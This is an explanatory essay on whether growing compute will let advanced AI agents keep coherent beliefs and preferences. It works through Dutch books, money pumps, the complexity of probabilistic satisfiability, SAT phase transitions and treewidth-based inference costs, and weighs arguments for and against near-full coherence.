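# Will growing compute make coherence affordable for advanced AI?

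## What coherence is and why keeping it costs compute

In decision theory and the philosophy of probability, a set of probabilities or preferences is coherent if they can all hold together without contradiction. A forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance is incoherent, because the two chances must add up to 100%. If the forecaster is willing to take either side of a bet at those odds, an opponent who notices this can win money whatever the weather does. The usual reason for expecting a capable agent, human or artificial, to move towards coherence is that contradictions like this one expose it to certain loss.

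Finding contradictions takes computation, though, and the amount can grow very fast with the number of beliefs. An agent with limited compute has to weigh the compute needed to look for contradictions against the harm of leaving them alone. People who study advanced AI disagree about which will outweigh the other as the systems grow, and the disagreement is hard to follow without exact definitions of both.

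### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own stated probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey mentioned the danger in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability". Bruno de Finetti turned it into a theorem in 1937. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) gives the theorem for a finite list of events: no Dutch book exists against the stated probabilities exactly when a single probability distribution fits them all.

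Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a distribution fits all the stated probabilities, then every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under it, so no bet can lose in every possible case. The other half has a geometric proof, in which each possible world is a point with a coordinate of 1 for every claim that is true there and 0 for every claim that is false. Coherent sets of probabilities are the weighted averages of these points, so they fill a solid region with the worlds at its corners. *Probabilistic Logic* (Nilsson, 1986) draws this region for three sentences. An incoherent set lies outside the region, so a plane separates the two, and the coefficients of that plane are the stakes of a Dutch book.

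Finger and De Bona give a puzzle in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that is small enough to solve by hand. Three friends have a regular table at a bar, and at least two of them are there every night. Each claims to come on only 60% of nights. Can they all be telling the truth?

Treat the claims as prices. A ticket on a friend costs 0.60 and pays 1 if that friend turns up tonight. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each friend, for 0.60 altogether. Only four worlds are possible, one for each pair and one with everybody present:

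| | 1 and 2 come | 1 and 3 come | 2 and 3 come | All come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Friend 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Friend 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payout on a third of each ticket | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Bettor's profit after paying 0.60 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.40 |

The bettor wins at least 0.067 every night, so the friends cannot all be right. The stake on a ticket is the amount it would pay out, which makes the total stake here exactly one unit. The largest sure loss per unit staked that a Dutch book can force is the guaranteed loss, and it serves from here on as the degree of incoherence. (Other measures exist; Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, for example, divide the sure loss by the amount that one side or the other must put up.)

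The same 0.067 is also how far the friends' claims are from making sense. At least two friends come every night, so the three true probabilities must add up to at least 2, but the claims add up to 1.8. At least one claim therefore has to rise by at least a third of the missing 0.2, which is 0.067. Raising all three to 0.667 is enough, because each friend comes with that probability if each pair has a one-in-three chance of being the pair at the table.

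In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use the guaranteed loss to score the forecasts of fifteen models. They prove that this loss always equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where the distance, *d*, is the largest difference on any claim. Under the distribution behind that coherent set, a bettor with one unit to stake earns at most *d* on average. Nobody can earn more than the average in every world, so the guaranteed loss is at most *d*. By the minimax theorem, a standard result about games between two opponents, some combination of bets guarantees a loss of *d*.

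This number measures how well a forecaster's probabilities fit together, not whether they are true. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by precisely 150% is perfectly coherent. The number also depends on which claims are open to betting. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) retells the friends' story with genes in patients and lets the bettor bet against the "at least two" rule as well, as three further claims held with probability 1. Staking one unit on each of the six claims wins at least 0.2, or 0.033 per unit staked. The loss per unit halves because the correction can be spread over six claims instead of three.

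### Updates and preferences

An agent also has to change its mind coherently. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, its probability of *A* after learning *E* should equal its old probability of *A* given *E*. Suppose an agent gives *E* a 50% chance and *A* an 80% chance if *E* holds, yet plans to lower its probability of *A* to 60% on learning *E*. A bookie can sell it bets at prices based on its current probabilities and, if *E* comes true, buy back the bet on *A* at the lower price. By the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent loses (0.8 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.10 whether or not *E* comes true.

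This is a weaker threat than the bar bet because the bookie needs to know the agent's plan in advance. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that an agent whose probabilities are coherent at each moment faces no Dutch book at any of those moments, however it updates them.

A money pump is the counterpart of a Dutch book for preferences. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The diner pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, swaps that for onion for free, then swaps the onion for mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less. Afriat's theorem plays roughly the same role for choices as de Finetti's does for probabilities. It shows that purchases at known prices fit some utility function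 exactly when they satisfy an axiom that rules out such cycles. Andrews also describes a test by Echenique and Saito of whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain an agent's choices.

### One column for every possible world

The table for the three friends is already the general method. Write one row for each claim and one column for each possible world, with a 1 where the claim is true. If *p* is the list of stated probabilities and *b* the list of stakes (negative for a bet against a claim), the guaranteed loss is

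L(*p*) = max over *b* of [ min over worlds *w* of Σ *bᵢ*(*wᵢ* − *pᵢ*) ], where Σ |*bᵢ*| ≤ 1.

The bettor chooses stakes to maximize profit in the least profitable world. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Andrews notes that the solving time grows only polynomially with the number of events and worlds.

Coherence is hard to keep because the number of worlds can be very large. A tester who chooses the questions can keep it small. The largest set of forecasts in Andrews and Sarkar covers four ranges of stock return on each of four days, which gives 4⁴ = 256 worlds. But *n* yes/no claims that do not constrain each other have 2ⁿ worlds. Ten claims give 1,024, thirty give about a billion, and three hundred give about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Logical ties among the claims rule out some worlds, as the bar's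 rule cut eight to four, but working out which ones to rule out also takes compute.

George Boole posed a version of this problem in 1854, which was to find the probability of an event from the probabilities of other events connected with it. Nilsson brought the problem to artificial intelligence, and thought that methods which write out the whole table became impractical at "a dozen or so sentences". It is now called probabilistic satisfiability, and the task is to decide whether any probability distribution fits a list of logical statements with a probability given for each. By de Finetti's theorem, this is equivalent to deciding whether a Dutch book exists.

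Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved the problem NP-complete. If any distribution fits *m* statements, then one that uses at most *m* + 1 worlds also fits, so a "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. The problem is also NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. This follows because ordinary logical satisfiability (can these statements all be true at once?) is the special case in which every probability is 1. A "no" answer is harder to check. The stakes of a Dutch book make a short list, but confirming that they win in every world means searching the worlds again.

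Checking coherence stays NP-complete even when each statement joins at most two simple claims with an "or", a case in which ordinary satisfiability is easy. The proof uses a network of points joined by lines, and asks whether three colours are enough to paint the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. An agent gives each point a one-third chance of each colour, and is certain that no point has two colours and that joined points differ. The thirds add up to 1, so in any world the agent allows, every point has exactly one colour and the painting is legal. If a legal painting exists, swapping its colours round gives three of them, and a one-third chance for each fits every belief. If none exists, the agent is incoherent, even though its beliefs about any single point or line are consistent. Checking this agent's coherence therefore amounts to solving the colouring problem.

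NP-hardness concerns the hardest inputs of a given size, but the inputs an agent typically meets may be much easier. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also give fast methods for some special cases, including two-claim statements whose connections never form a loop. Solvers avoid writing out the full table. They start with a few columns, each a possible world, and search for others that would help, so the difficulty moves to the search. Finger and De Bona cite programs from around 1990 that handled 140 variables and 300 sentences.

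They also tested random problems with 40 variables, four of which had probabilities attached. The share of consistent problems changed abruptly at about four constraints per variable. When they raised the number of probabilities from four to six, their first method became almost impractical around that point. Hard problems seem to fall within a narrow range of constraints per variable, at least among random problems. Real agents don't form beliefs at random, so the experiment can't show whether their beliefs fall within that range.

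### Checking, repairing and re-checking

An agent's enforcement cost is the compute it spends finding and removing contradictions. Checking, the search for a Dutch book, uses only part of that compute.

To repair inconsistent probabilities, Nilsson suggested moving them to a "nearby" consistent point. The linear program that measures the guaranteed loss also yields such a point, so finding one takes almost no computation beyond the check. But other repairs are possible. The friends could all move to 0.667, friend 1 could move to 0.80 while the others stay at 0.60, or all three could keep their numbers and accept that the table is sometimes emptier than they thought. Each repair removes the Dutch book, so choosing among them requires evidence about who really goes to the bar. Nilsson also recognized this and proposed adjusting a user's probabilities more than an expert's.

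An agent must check its coherence again when new information arrives. Georgakopoulos and colleagues repeat a small example of Nilsson's in which *A* has probability 0.8 and *B* has 0.3, which is coherent, and then "if *A* then *B*" is given probability 0.6. That statement is true only when *A* is false or *B* is true, so its probability can be at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the three probabilities together are incoherent. An agent that passed an earlier check may therefore fail after an update. Andrews and Sarkar note that adding events to a set can raise the guaranteed loss but never lower it. For an agent that learns all the time, re-checking may well be the largest of these demands on compute.

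### When to stop

The cost ratio is the enforcement cost divided by the loss the contradiction would cause if left in place. Suppose the three friends accept bets at their odds for a total stake of 30 units. They lose 2 units to the Dutch book, so if finding and fixing the contradiction uses compute worth half a unit, the ratio is 0.25 and the fix is worth making. At a total stake of 3 units they lose only 0.2, so the ratio is 2.5 and they do better to leave the contradiction alone. Contradictions that an agent leaves in place for this reason are called tolerated incoherence.

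Some contradictions take much less compute to remove than others, so the sensible policy is to keep removing them until the next repair would use more resources than it saves. The comparison should cover only the next repair, because the average over all repairs can look favorable long after the latest ones have stopped being worthwhile. This rule is hard to follow because an agent has to guess what a check will save before it knows what the check will find.

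The loss side of the ratio is also hard to estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a "sure" loss need not be an actual one, since the agent may never meet a clever bookie or may refuse to bet. It adds that for most agents, trying to remove the inconsistencies that come from missing some complex logical truth would be "both hopeless and counterproductive". But incoherence can cause losses even without a bookie. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a hospital administrator choosing between a $1,000,000 transplant that saves one life and $10,000 of hygiene training that saves an expected hundred. An administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible but funds the transplant and skips the training loses lives that the same money could have saved.

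Views differ on how coherent AI systems will become as they gain compute and capability. One view is that advanced systems will become almost fully coherent, because checking for contradictions will get easier while mistakes will do more damage as the stakes rise. Another is that the work of checking will outgrow any compute budget, so full coherence will stay out of reach. A third is that full coherence is the wrong target, because an agent only needs to avoid contradictions that opponents with limited compute could find and exploit.

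## The view that coherence will become affordable

People who expect advanced AI to become almost fully coherent make two claims. One is that incoherence makes an agent lose things it wants, so there will always be some pressure to remove it. The other is that removing it will usually take little compute, because the hardest inputs are rare and most beliefs depend directly on only a few others. Their view needs both claims, because incoherence will mostly remain if removing it uses more resources than it saves or if nobody has a reason to remove it.

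### Waste as a source of pressure

The diner who paid a penny to swap pizza toppings in a circle lost it to someone offering swaps, but an agent can also waste resources when nobody is exploiting it. In an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing, however much she likes oranges. Her trades are a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, keeping her fruit) is better in some respect she cares about and worse in none.

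Inconsistent attitudes to risk have the same effect. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. This is a version of the Allais paradox. The second choice is the first with a coin flip in front of it, where the player gets nothing on heads. Suppose a switch sets which option the player gets on tails, and it starts at the $1 million. The player pays a penny to move it to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the player faces the original choice and pays another penny to move the switch back.

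The same essay acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems, so its prediction is approximate. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the usual argument to account for this limit in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. In this version, advanced AI will tend to be coherent up to the point "where becoming more coherent isn't worth the cost". This is the stopping rule described earlier, and how coherent the agent ends up depends on how quickly the resources needed for further repairs increase. The reconstruction also includes the claim that the remaining contradictions will probably be too subtle for people to anticipate, which depends on the people as well as the AI.

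Grace does not endorse the whole argument but thinks the pressure toward coherence is real. It can act on the agent itself, which may notice and fix its contradictions, on whoever builds or trains the agent, and through competition with more coherent agents. One of Grace's examples is an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evenings only, a worse deal than the original $5 membership. The user, the developer, and an assistant that cares about the user's money all have a reason to change how the assistant makes decisions.

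Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that coherence rules out no behavior at all. A creature twitching on the ground might want exactly that series of twitches, and so always get what it wants. Grace answers that coherence depends on how well behavior fits the preferences an agent actually has. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one because they are happy there and the other because they can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Their behavior looks the same from outside, but only the second couple has a reason to change it.

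The strength of the pressure toward coherence is unknown. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), several conditions must hold before it changes an agent. The agent must be able to detect the contradiction in its preferences and change them. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than accept it because it liked every trade that led to it. Difficulty of detection raises the enforcement cost, and a small chance of loss reduces the benefit of repair, so either one raises the cost ratio. The pressure could act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

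Humans still fall for the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, which is some evidence that coherence develops slowly. Grace doesn't think this settles much, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took human evolution very long. Competition may also get harsher over time. *Agency and Coherence* argues that selection favors replicators whose reflexes never undo their own progress, and that the pressure on the others grows once coherent agents are common, because a coherent rival has a reason to create damaging situations that an incoherent replicator would meet only by chance among dead matter.

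Another version of the argument starts from tasks instead of agents. A large engineering project takes thousands of actions over weeks or months, and a system that keeps undoing its own work will never finish it. A system that does finish must have acted consistently towards the goal throughout. AI companies want systems that can complete longer and longer tasks, so they select for this kind of coherence whether or not they care about it.

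That seems right, but a model can work consistently on one project and still be inconsistent elsewhere. Its trained weights might hold conflicting tendencies that only show up in other settings, and its beliefs about things unrelated to the project could stay open to Dutch books. To fix these inconsistencies, the model would have to study and change itself, using compute that could have gone to learning about the world.

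### Must preferences be complete?

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher EJT argues that the case from dominated strategies has a false premise. The premise is that, according to some theorem, any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is liable to follow dominated strategies. EJT examines the theorems usually cited and finds that none of them establishes this.

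The best-known coherence theorem, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. It has nothing to do with dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is the most relevant of the three. It shows that a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already transitive and complete.

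Completeness, one of the four axioms, means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose between two options can still violate completeness by neither preferring one nor being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take either one as soon as it contains an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, even if a dollar is added to the egg. EJT calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps doesn't maximize expected utility.

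In a money pump for gaps, the agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, which it doesn't consider worse. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, which it also doesn't consider worse than what it's giving up, and ends up a dollar poorer. But its preferences didn't force it to make both swaps. EJT points out that the agent is safe if it never chooses anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one.

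Some defenders of the original argument reply that leaving out completeness was a harmless slip, because the conclusion does follow from the complete class theorem once completeness is added as a condition. EJT answers that completeness is a large part of what the argument was meant to establish. Defenders can also cite a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, which gives a money pump for each of the four axioms. EJT replies that the pump for completeness fails against an agent that follows the rule, and that the other three pumps assume completeness.

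EJT's point about completeness looks correct, but it has less effect on how much computation coherence takes than the post's title suggests. It doesn't affect the Dutch book theorem for probabilities. An agent can also have gaps in its preferences and still be coherent in the sense used here, because a gap is not a contradiction. EJT's rule does require the agent to remember the options it has turned down and compare each new one with them, but this is probably much less work than ranking every possible outcome. If EJT is right, agents are pushed towards something that takes less computation than expected utility maximization.

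### Where the hard instances are

A problem can be NP-hard even if its hard inputs are rare. Researchers have mapped where the hard inputs occur mostly by studying 3-SAT, a standard satisfiability problem. Each input has *n* true/false variables and *m* clauses, and each clause joins three variables, any of which may be negated, with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true. Random inputs are easy to generate, and the ratio *m*/*n* measures how tightly the clauses constrain the variables.

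With few clauses per variable, almost any early guess leads to a solution. With many, a wrong guess runs into a contradiction after a few steps, and the solver can quickly show that there is no solution. In between, the solver follows wrong guesses for a long time before reaching a contradiction. In Finger and De Bona's summary of the known figures, almost all random 3-SAT problems have a solution when the ratio of clauses to variables is below 3, almost none do when it is above 6, and half do at about 4.3, where the hardest problems also cluster.

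There has to be a boundary because each clause rules out one assignment in eight. A random problem with n variables and m clauses therefore has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. This average falls below 1 at about 5.2 clauses per variable. The real boundary comes earlier because solutions are concentrated in a minority of problems. With 40 variables and 172 clauses (4.3 per variable), the average is about 117 solutions, even though roughly half of the problems have none.

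Gent and Walsh, in *The SAT Phase Transition*, found the same easy-hard-easy pattern in the median difficulty of several classes of random problems, including some that mix clauses of different lengths. Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues, in *2+ P-SAT*, report that heuristic methods often find exact solutions to NP-complete problems but fail badly at the boundary. Even where the median difficulty is low, though, some problems can be very hard. Gent and Walsh (1996), in *The satisfiability constraint gap*, found a region where problems typically have few constraints and many solutions but vary enormously in difficulty.

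Finger and De Bona's random problems with 40 variables, described earlier, suggest that coherence checking behaves in the same way. They generated 100 problems at each ratio and raised the ratio in steps of 0.2. Solving time peaked near 4, where the share of coherent problems also changed. They had expected the peak to be a little below 4.3, because each stated probability adds a constraint that a solution must meet.

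Their first method translated the whole question into ordinary satisfiability, including the binary arithmetic for multiplying and adding probabilities. For *k* stated probabilities, the translation has on the order of *k*³ log *k* variables and as many clauses, which helps explain why even six probabilities were almost too many near the peak.

The second method avoids the arithmetic. It starts with a distribution that matches the stated probabilities but need not follow the logical rules, then uses a satisfiability solver to find permitted worlds to swap in, one at a time. This is a form of the column search described earlier, known as column generation. For the three friends at the bar, the method starts with a 0.4 chance that nobody comes and a 0.6 chance that everybody does. That matches their claims but breaks the rule about having at least two at the table.

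Two swaps later, the distribution can look like this:

| Who comes | Probability | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Friends 2 and 3 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Friends 1 and 2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Friends 1 and 3 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Friend 1 alone | 0.2 | No |

No further swap helps. The claims add up to 0.2 less than the rule requires, so the night with one friend needs a probability of at least 0.2, and the solver reports that the claims are incoherent.

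With this method Finger and De Bona tested problems with 150 variables and 12 stated probabilities, using 200 problems at each ratio. Difficulty peaked at a ratio of about 3.9. Away from the peak, the solver took 0.76 seconds to find a coherent distribution for 50 probabilities over 400 variables, and 29.4 seconds to show that a problem with 100 probabilities over 200 variables was incoherent. These are 2011 programs, so their times are a poor guide to what is possible now, but they show that a check can take little time when the ratio is favorable.

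A conventional linear-programming method showed no peak on the 40-variable problems, but it took much longer than the translation into satisfiability. It had to treat every logical rule as another probability to match. Other variations of the algorithms can also partly hide the peak, so its absence may be due more to the solver than to the problems.

Real beliefs, unlike random clauses, tend to cluster, and a few of them, such as what day it is or whom one is talking to, bear on many others. Kambhampati and Liu (2013), in *Phase Transition and Network Structure in Realistic SAT Problems*, tested both features with a solver they wrote as high-school students. In one set of problems, variables that had already appeared were more likely to appear again. In the other, clauses mostly drew on variables from the same cluster. Both sets still had a transition, but at a lower ratio of clauses to variables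 than uniformly random problems. Kambhampati and Liu expected the problems with a few dominant variables to be easy once those variables had values.

This only partly supports the hope that structure makes checking easier, because the hard region moved but did not vanish. When an agent learns new facts about things it already has beliefs about, it also adds constraints, which could move it from the easy region on the left into the peak.

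### Beliefs that depend on only a few others

Coherence is more likely to become feasible if beliefs form a sparse network. Suppose heavy rain can raise a river, a high river can close a road, and a closed road can delay a delivery. The agent gives heavy rain a probability of 0.5. It gives a high river a probability of 0.7 if it rains heavily and 0.1 if not, a road closure 0.6 if the river is high and 0.1 if not, and a late delivery 0.9 if the road closes and 0.2 if not. The agent must then calculate the overall probability of a late delivery.

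One method is to list all 16 possible worlds, multiply out the probability of each, and add up the eight in which the delivery is late. But once the state of the river is known, rain has no further bearing on the road, so the agent can work along the chain and forget each claim after using it:

- High river: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40
- Closed road: 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.30
- Late delivery: 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.41

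Each link takes two multiplications and one addition. Computing the exact answer for a chain of 300 claims would take 299 such steps, while listing every possible world would take about 10⁹⁰ entries.

Loops make this harder. If heavy rain also slows the delivery vans directly, the agent can't forget about the rain after the first step. It has to keep the probability of every combination of rain and road until it reaches the delivery. Treewidth measures how much harder loops make the calculation. It is defined on a graph with a line between any two claims that appear together in one of the agent's tables. The claims are removed one at a time, and each removal joins up all the remaining neighbors of the removed claim, since the calculation now has to track them together. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbors that any claim has when it is removed, in the order that makes this number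 smallest. It is 1 for a chain or a tree, 2 once the rain affects the vans directly, and *m* for a square grid with *m* claims on each side.

Removing a claim with *w* neighbors requires a table covering *w* + 1 claims. If there are *n* claims with *k* possible values each, the cost of exact inference is therefore roughly

cost ≈ *n* × *k*^(*w* + 1).

For 300 yes/no claims this gives:

| Treewidth | Approximate number of table entries |
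|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 600,000 |
| 20 | 600 million |
| 50 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 100 | 8 × 10³² |

The number of claims matters much less than the treewidth, because adding just 1 to the treewidth doubles the computation, as does doubling the number of claims. Finding the best order is NP-hard, but simple rules of thumb often produce a good one.

An agent that calculates all its probabilities exactly from one such network is safe from Dutch books, because all its answers come from a single distribution. The only computation it needs to stay coherent is inference, with no separate search for contradictions. So if the treewidth of an agent's beliefs stays low as it learns more, coherence will take little computation however much it knows. But the agent might get a low treewidth by leaving out real connections. If it ignored the effect of rain on the vans, it would stay perfectly coherent but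 get worse at predicting deliveries.

### Checking each entry against its neighbors

An agent can sometimes establish that a large body of stored results is consistent without looking at all of it at once. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* explains this with a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. A program that works out every number from scratch takes exponentially longer as the sequence gets longer, while one that caches its earlier results takes time proportional to the sequence's length.

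Now suppose something corrupts the cache, and three neighboring entries read 3, 5 and 11. You can tell from those three entries alone that the last should be 8. If the first two entries in the list are right and every later entry is the sum of the two before it, the whole list is right.

Plans can work in the same way. In the essay's second example, a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. On each turn the player may add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is a multiple of 5, or make a fourth move, which halves the number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. A move that would take the number out of this range does nothing. Each number has a score, and only the final number's score counts. Trying every sequence of moves means checking 4¹⁰, or about a million, for each starting number.

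A cache can instead store the best score still reachable from each number at each turn. Each entry must equal the highest entry that one move can reach on the next turn, a relation known as a Bellman equation. From 23, for example, the moves lead to 23 (doubling does nothing here), 25, 22 and 70, so the entry for 23 must equal the highest of the next turn's entries for those four numbers. There are 1,000 such relations, with four look-ups each. If they all hold and the final scores are right, a player who always moves to the number with the highest entry plays the game perfectly.

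The relations are the same whatever the final scores are, so an agent can test its plans for this kind of consistency without first deciding what it ultimately wants. A plan that fails the test doesn't maximize any score that depends only on the final outcome. Allowing scores for the steps along the way would weaken the test, because with enough freedom to choose them, almost any behavior would pass, including the twitching of Shah's creature.

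The essay covers only exact consistency and leaves out chance, but small errors stay small in this game. If each relation is off by at most *e*, the stored values for the first turn are off by at most 10*e*, because the highest of several numbers is off by no more than the largest error among them.

The size of the cache limits the method. The game has 100 states, but a world described by 300 yes/no facts has about 10⁹⁰, and no agent can store an entry for each. A practical agent has to estimate the values with a learned function, such as the neural networks used in some forms of reinforcement learning, and can then check only a sample of the relations.

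For probabilities, too, whether local checks are enough depends on the treewidth. Suppose an agent has one probability table for rain and the river and another for the river and the road. If both give the river a 0.40 chance of being high, some single distribution fits both, and the same holds for a chain of any length. In a loop, tables can agree wherever they overlap and still fit no single distribution. For example, an agent might give each of three claims a 50% chance and be certain that any two of them have opposite answers. Any two of its tables agree on the claim they share, but no world fits all three, since two of any three yes/no answers must match. In general, the agent has to check overlapping clusters of up to *w* + 1 claims, where *w* is the treewidth. For a treewidth of 2, that means three claims at a time. For a treewidth of 30, it means clusters of up to 31 claims, and a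 cluster that size has about two billion possible states.

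## The view that full coherence stays out of reach

A computer can go through the two billion or so states of a cluster of 31 claims, but not the roughly 2.5 × 10³⁰ states of a cluster of 101. People who think full coherence will stay out of reach expect an agent's clusters to keep growing as it learns, until they are too large for whatever compute it gains. They also have a more general reason for doubt that doesn't depend on clusters.

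### Compute for the world or for oneself

An agent becomes more capable mostly by learning about the world, but to become more coherent it has to learn what it believes and wants, where these clash, and what to change. Both kinds of learning use compute. Any agent is small next to the world it lives in, so it always has more to learn about the world, and compute used to examine itself is not available for that. An agent with 100 times the compute of today's AI systems would face the same tradeoff, because it would still be small next to the world.

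Humans also seem to face a tradeoff between gaining influence and becoming more coherent. Someone who wants more influence might save money, study, or get to know powerful people. Someone troubled by conflicting desires might take months off to work out which ones to keep. These activities have little in common, and people who try to remove every inner conflict can spend their lives on it and achieve little else.

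The way minds learn may also make full coherence harder to reach. Children and language models pick up many habits from others long before they can reflect on them. By the time they can, the habits have become intertwined and are hard to notice by introspection.

This argument uses "coherence" broadly, to mean having no conflicting drives. One reply is that an agent only has to avoid dominated strategies, which capable people mostly do when they pursue a clear goal such as making money.

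The argument establishes that coherence always competes with other uses of compute, but not how much incoherence will remain. If an agent uses 1% of its compute to put its beliefs in order, a hundredfold increase in compute gives it 100 times as much for that work. That would be enough if the work grew in proportion to the agent's compute, so the view depends on the work growing faster than compute.

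In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain why the world will always be bigger than the agent. The agent is part of the world, so an exact model of the world would have to include the agent's own memory and everything else, which can't fit in that memory. Other agents add to the problem, because predicting an agent of similar size can take as much compute as that agent uses, and that agent may be trying to predict the first agent at the same time.

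Being small relative to the world limits an agent's accuracy more directly than its coherence. A small agent could hold one crude probability distribution over a few thousand claims and be perfectly coherent but often wrong, like a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150%. In practice, though, a small agent in a big world tends to keep many partial models, of the weather, traffic and customer demand, for example. These models won't agree where they overlap unless the agent uses compute to reconcile them.

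### Links between claims

A one-line proof shows why adding claims never lowers the guaranteed loss, as long as the old probabilities stay the same:

L(*p*₁, …, *pₙ*, *pₙ*₊₁) ≥ L(*p*₁, …, *pₙ*), because a bettor can stake nothing on the new claim and place the old bets.

(The three friends' loss per unit did fall when the "at least two" rule became three more claims open to betting. But that change also let in worlds that the rule had excluded.)

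A new claim with no link to the old ones doesn't change the guaranteed loss. Andrews and Sarkar saw this when they asked a language model about two stocks. When they pooled the questions about each stock on its own, the guaranteed loss was the larger of the two separate losses. When they added 16 questions about both stocks together, the loss rose by 0.00244 on average, or about a quarter of a cent per dollar staked. In another comparison, with the number of questions held fixed, the sets with richer links were again less coherent. The model answered each question in a separate session, so it couldn't check one answer against another. The experiment therefore measures how much incoherence the links produce when the model can't correct it.

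An agent that learns more usually gains links faster than claims. It can learn a new link without learning a new claim, for example that heavy rain slows the delivery vans as well as raising the river. A new claim also often comes with several links. "Today is a public holiday" bears on the traffic, the number of vans and whether anyone is at home to take the parcel.

The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the number of claims. Suppose one pair in every hundred has a direct link:

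| Claims | Possible pairs | Links | Links per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 44,850 | 450 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 4.5 million | 45,000 | 15 |
| 30,000 | 450 million | 4.5 million | 150 |

The share of linked pairs could fall as the agent learns more. If each claim bore directly on at most four others, however much the agent knew, the number of links would grow only in proportion to the number of claims. Exact inference could still require too much compute. In a square grid, no claim has more than four neighbors, but a grid with 100 claims on each side has a treewidth of 100. By the formula for the compute that exact inference requires, an agent that has just enough compute for a grid of 900 claims could handle about 1,300 with 100 times as much.

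The network of a real agent's beliefs may well have a lower treewidth than a grid, but nobody has measured the treewidth of everything a capable agent believes. This is probably the biggest gap in the evidence on both sides.

### A logic puzzle inside a belief network

A Bayesian network, like the example of the rain, the river, the road and the delivery, is a set of claims linked by arrows. Each claim has a table giving its probability for every combination of true and false among the claims that point to it. A network can be very hard to use even when its tables are small and simple. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard by turning any 3-SAT problem into such a network. An exercise on a companion site to a standard AI textbook, aimacode's *Investigate the complexity of exact inference*,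 outlines one way to do this.

Take a formula with three propositions and three clauses:

(*a* or *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or not *b* or *c*) and (*a* or not *b* or not *c*)

The network has one claim for each proposition, each true with probability 1/2, and one claim for each clause, with arrows from the clause's three propositions. The table for a clause has eight rows, with probability 1 in the seven rows that make the clause true and 0 in the other. A final claim, "every clause is true", has an arrow from each clause.

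| Clause | Only combination that breaks it |
|---|---|
| *a* or *b* or *c* | all three false |
| not *a* or not *b* or *c* | *a* and *b* true, *c* false |
| *a* or not *b* or not *c* | *a* false, *b* and *c* true |

The eight combinations of coins are equally likely and the clauses rule out three of them, so the last claim has a probability of 5/8. In general, its probability is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of propositions, so it is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for exact inference would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. It would also count the solutions quickly, which is thought to be harder still.

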